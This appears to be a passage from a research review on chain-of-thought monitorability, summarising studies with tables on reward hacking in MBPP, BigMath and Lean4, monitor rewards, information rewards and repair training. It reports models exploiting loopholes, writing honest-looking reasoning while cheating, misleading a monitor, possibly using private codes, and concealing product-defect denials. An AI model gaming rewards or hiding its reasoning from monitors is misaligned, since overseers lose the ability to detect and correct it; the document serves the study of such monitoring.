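The researchers deliberately made cheating likely, by fine-tuning on examples of it in MBPP and hinting at the loophole in BigMath, so the results provide little evidence about how often models cheat in ordinary training. The monitor was another Qwen model of the same size, which read the prompt and the reasoning but not the output. The table shows averages from the end of training, with the information estimate in nats.

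| Environment | Reward | Information estimate | Monitor accuracy | Outputs that cheat | Genuine successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Task | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.7% | 3.3% |
| MBPP | Task and monitor | 0.004 | 28.5% | 72.0% | 25.4% |
| MBPP | Task, monitor and information | 0.030 | 88.9% | 11.9% | 71.2% |
| BigMath | Task | −0.116 | 31.9% | 99.1% | 0.6% |
| BigMath | Task and monitor | −0.160 | 6.4% | 96.9% | 1.4% |
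| BigMath | Task, monitor and information | 0.069 | 94.3% | 1.3% | 19.0% |
| Lean4 | Task | 0.019 | 16.0% | 85.1% | 13.6% |
| Lean4 | Task and monitor | 0.023 | 0.8% | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| Lean4 | Task, monitor and information | 0.059 | 51.2% | 25.8% | 23.3% |

Since some of the estimates are negative, they are better for comparing runs than as absolute amounts.

When models were trained on task reward alone, monitor accuracy fell sharply in BigMath and Lean4, even though the reward did not depend on the reasoning. The models wrote what looked like genuine working, including correct intermediate steps, and then used the loophole. In a repeat of the Lean4 experiment with a different model, Gemma-4-12B, accuracy similarly fell from 73.5% to 17.1%. Accuracy stayed high in MBPP, but the reasoning there was sparse and the monitor was instructed to treat a missing general solution as a sign of cheating,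 so it may have been reacting more to missing reasoning than to anything the model disclosed.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found the same problem with a cleaner comparison. They trained two copies of each model on the same prompts, one with a correct reward and one with a flawed reward. The flawed rewards favoured breaking a word limit, preferring one company's model when judging between two responses, and failing some of the tests in a coding task. Across three models, those trained on flawed rewards cheated 87% of the time on average, and a monitor flagged only 18% of the cheating responses. On the word-limit task, some outputs were three times too long even though the reasoning was mainly about staying within the limit.

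A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained evidence of cheating. On the judging task, where the models rarely mentioned the bias, the stronger monitor caught no more cheating than a weaker one.

Both studies used rewards that a model could earn by doing the wrong thing. With sounder rewards, the results are mixed. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two models on mathematics, code, science and instruction-following, rewarding only correct answers and format. They scored the monitor by multiplying its true positive rate by its true negative rate. Depending on the training data, the best score in the first 300 steps was 0.06 to 0.17 above the starting score, but taking the best score would favour a gain even if scores only fluctuated. The later change from that peak ranged from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.09. Training on varied data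 or on instruction-following helped most.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers that depend more on the reasoning. A monitor's results can therefore improve without the model routing any less computation around the monitored channel.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured that dependence directly. They trained a small Qwen model on 40 tasks, then cut its reasoning short at successive points to see how much the answer changed. The reasoning became less important to the answer on 19 tasks, and on 17 it became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Where both ended up low, training the model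 to answer without reasoning worked about as well as training it with reasoning. This fits the necessity argument that task reward tends to preserve informative reasoning when the model needs it to do the task.

### Monitor reward

Baker and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor can leave the unwanted behaviour in place while the reasoning stops showing it. In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, adding a monitor reward lowered monitor accuracy in all three environments. The final accuracies of 28.5%, 6.4% and 0.8% are close to what a monitor would score by calling every response honest (28.0%, 3.1% and 1.6%). In MBPP, cheating declined for about the first 400 steps, then returned once the model had learned to mislead the monitor.

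Other measurements gave little warning. The final information estimate was lower than under task reward alone only in BigMath, and slightly higher in the other two environments. A language model also rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning how completely it explains the route to the answer. Legibility stayed above 3.9 throughout. In BigMath, adding the monitor reward evidently made the reasoning more detailed but also more misleading, since coverage rose from 2.13 to 3.27 while monitor accuracy fell from 31.9% to 6.4%.

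Adversarial debiasing has the same weakness, since a network can learn to pass a particular test without changing what the test was meant to measure. The monitor here was also frozen, so it was probably easier to defeat than an adversary that keeps learning.

The comparison with debiasing is limited because the goals differ. In debiasing, the engineer wants the network to hide the named attribute from every possible attacker. In monitoring, the engineer wants the cheating to stop and, until it does, wants the reasoning to show it, so a model that hides its cheating from every possible reader has failed completely. As in Zhou and Tao's runs, a low monitor score can occur with little cheating or a lot, so rewarding low scores encourages both honesty and concealment.

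### Keeping reasoning out of the reward

Many developers try to protect the reasoning by never rewarding it directly. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes monitorability as an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. OpenAI has also said that its models' reasoning is generally easy to monitor, but warned that this may not last. Monitorability dropped with GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the warning is justified.

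Keeping the reasoning separate from the reward is also hard in practice. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Exposure alone doesn't show that the models' reasoning became less informative. The task-reward results suggest that even perfect separation wouldn't be enough, since monitor accuracy collapsed in BigMath and Lean4 without any reward on the reasoning.

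### Rewarding informative reasoning

Optimists reply that developers can reward informativeness directly. This approach has one advantage over debiasing, because a successful classifier gives only a lower bound on the information present, and that is enough for monitoring. If a monitor reliably predicts cheating from the reasoning, the reasoning contains the information and at least that monitor can read it.

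When Anwar and colleagues added the information reward to the task and monitor rewards, cheating fell to 11.9% in MBPP, 1.3% in BigMath and 25.8% in Lean4. This is likely because honest work scores well on both the monitor and information rewards. If the model cheats after writing reasoning that looks honest, it still scores well on the monitor reward but gets little information reward, because the reasoning doesn't predict the output.

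The high monitor accuracies in these runs are weaker evidence. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored 88.1%, 98.7% and about 74% in the three environments, and the real monitor did not clearly beat that score in any of them. Cheating did fall, but these accuracies don't show whether the monitor would catch the cheating that remained.

The information reward also had drawbacks. Models trained on the true objective succeeded more often, at 78.3%, 23.6% and 34.1%. The reward's strength had to be tuned for each model, and setting it too high made a smaller Qwen model produce degenerate outputs. An alternative that rewarded reasoning whenever it led the monitor to the correct verdict worked better on Lean4, with 80.8% monitor accuracy and 6.3% cheating. But this requires knowing which outputs cheat, and a developer who knew that could reward honest work directly.

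The simplest way to game the information reward is to copy the output into the reasoning. In Lean4, 53% of the reasoning texts contained the complete output, compared with none under the true objective. Deleting the copied passages changed monitor accuracy by less than two points in every environment, so copying doesn't explain the results. Anwar and colleagues interpret the copying mostly as drafting, since the models sometimes revised the drafts.

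### Repairing reasoning after training has damaged it

A follow-up asks whether training can restore reasoning that has already become uninformative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use the same estimate in a separate training stage with no task reward and no monitor. They change the objective in two ways:

- Training concentrates on the least informative 75% of reasoning texts, so that the model can't raise its score just by improving texts that are already good.
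- A constraint limits how far the model's outputs after a given prompt and piece of reasoning can move from those of the original model. This makes it costly to give familiar words a private meaning.

Researchers tested the repair method on three kinds of damage to monitorability. In the first test, they trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to shorten its reasoning on science questions, then applied the repair using the same questions. On a related set of harder science questions, the repair recovered 56% of the average loss in monitorability while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It partly transferred to other subjects, recovering 42% of the loss on a broad academic test and 24% on competition mathematics.

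Those percentages come from a language model's ratings of coverage and legibility, and in BigMath the coverage rating had risen while the monitor was failing. They are good evidence that the model restored missing steps, but not that a monitor would catch more misbehaviour.

The second test addresses this more directly. The researchers took a Qwen model that had learned to cheat on MBPP while misleading a monitor, and measured detection and false alarms separately:

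| Training | Programs that cheat | Cheats detected | False alarms | Genuine successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 11.2% |
| Information reward without the constraint | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 20.7% |
| Information reward with the constraint | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 48.6% |

With the constraint, undetected cheats fell from 85% of all programs to 17%. Most of this drop came from less cheating, since the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats.

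In a swap test, the researchers gave the original model reasoning written by the repaired one. The original model wrote correct programs 47.6% of the time with this reasoning, compared with 12.0% with its own. The repaired model reached 48.2%. Nearly all the improvement therefore came through the written reasoning, which is strong evidence that the text influences the output on this task.

In the third test, synthetic documents had taught GPT-OSS-120B to deny product defects to customers and to conceal this in its reasoning. The repair cut false denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of responses about defective products. The monitor detected 39.5% of false denials before the repair and 93.1% of those that remained after it.

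The method also helped models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately damaged. On three safety benchmarks, two monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses from partial reasoning. One monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) rose from 60.5% to 70.2% on HarmBench and by three to five points on the other two benchmarks. The researchers have not yet tested whether such gains survive further training against a monitor, or whether the method works on failures that arise naturally in stronger models.

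### Informative to whom?

The information estimate uses the trained model's own probabilities, so it measures how much information the model can extract from its reasoning, not how much a person can. In the example with four programs, reasoning in a private code could still score 2 bits if the model could decode it, even though a human reader would learn nothing from it.

Anwar and colleagues tested this with simple equations. They rewarded a three-billion-parameter Qwen model for reaching the right answer while making the monitor predict a wrong one. Without the information reward, the model was right about 60% of the time and the monitor rejected almost all its reasoning. With the information reward, one of five runs went back to showing complete, readable working, and its answers were nearly perfect. Three still misled the monitor some of the time. The remaining run produced text that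 the monitor couldn't interpret, yet it had by far the highest information estimate.

That run also failed at the task, which suggests that this model couldn't reason well in a form the monitor couldn't read. A more capable model might be able to. The researchers propose calculating the estimate from another model's predictions, but they haven't tried it. This would reward only information that the other model could extract. The constraint in *Monitorability Is Trainable* should make private codes less likely, but it doesn't rule them out.

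The measure can also miss reasoning that is useful to people. Suppose a prompt makes a model cheat the same way every time. The prompt then fully determines the output, so I(O;Z|X) is zero even if the reasoning openly describes the cheat. A person who had never seen the model respond to that prompt would still learn a lot from reading the reasoning.

Other methods train models to disclose specific things in plain language. Yan and Hewitt had a language model compare high- and low-reward outputs and describe what the reward seemed to favour. They retrained each model with this description in half its prompts, teaching it to produce the same reasoning without the description. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%. False alarms also rose for models trained on correct rewards, especially on the judging task. The method also depends on someone being able to infer the flaw from the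 outputs.

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three models to explain how a cue or pressure in the prompt affected their answers. One prompt asked how to market a privacy app that secretly collects data, and warned that downloads would suffer without a privacy claim. Before training, one model wrote that it must refuse to deceive anyone, then advertised privacy anyway. After training, it still made the privacy claim but linked it to the pressure for downloads.

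Fu and colleagues point out that a common score can exaggerate such progress. Suppose a bad outcome occurs 80% of the time with the pressure and 40% without it, and a monitor flags 60% of the bad outcomes under pressure. Its detection rate for the outcomes that the pressure caused could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. They therefore report an optimistic and a pessimistic score, based on the two ends of this range. Across three training methods, three models and three monitors, the optimistic score improved in all 27 combinations and the pessimistic score in 26.

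One of Fu and colleagues' methods gives its highest reward when the model follows the pressure and admits it, even if the answer is deceptive. A model that ignores the pressure gets no reward, so this method could encourage the behaviour it is meant to expose. They also didn't test whether the trained models would keep disclosing the pressure's influence when instructed to conceal it.
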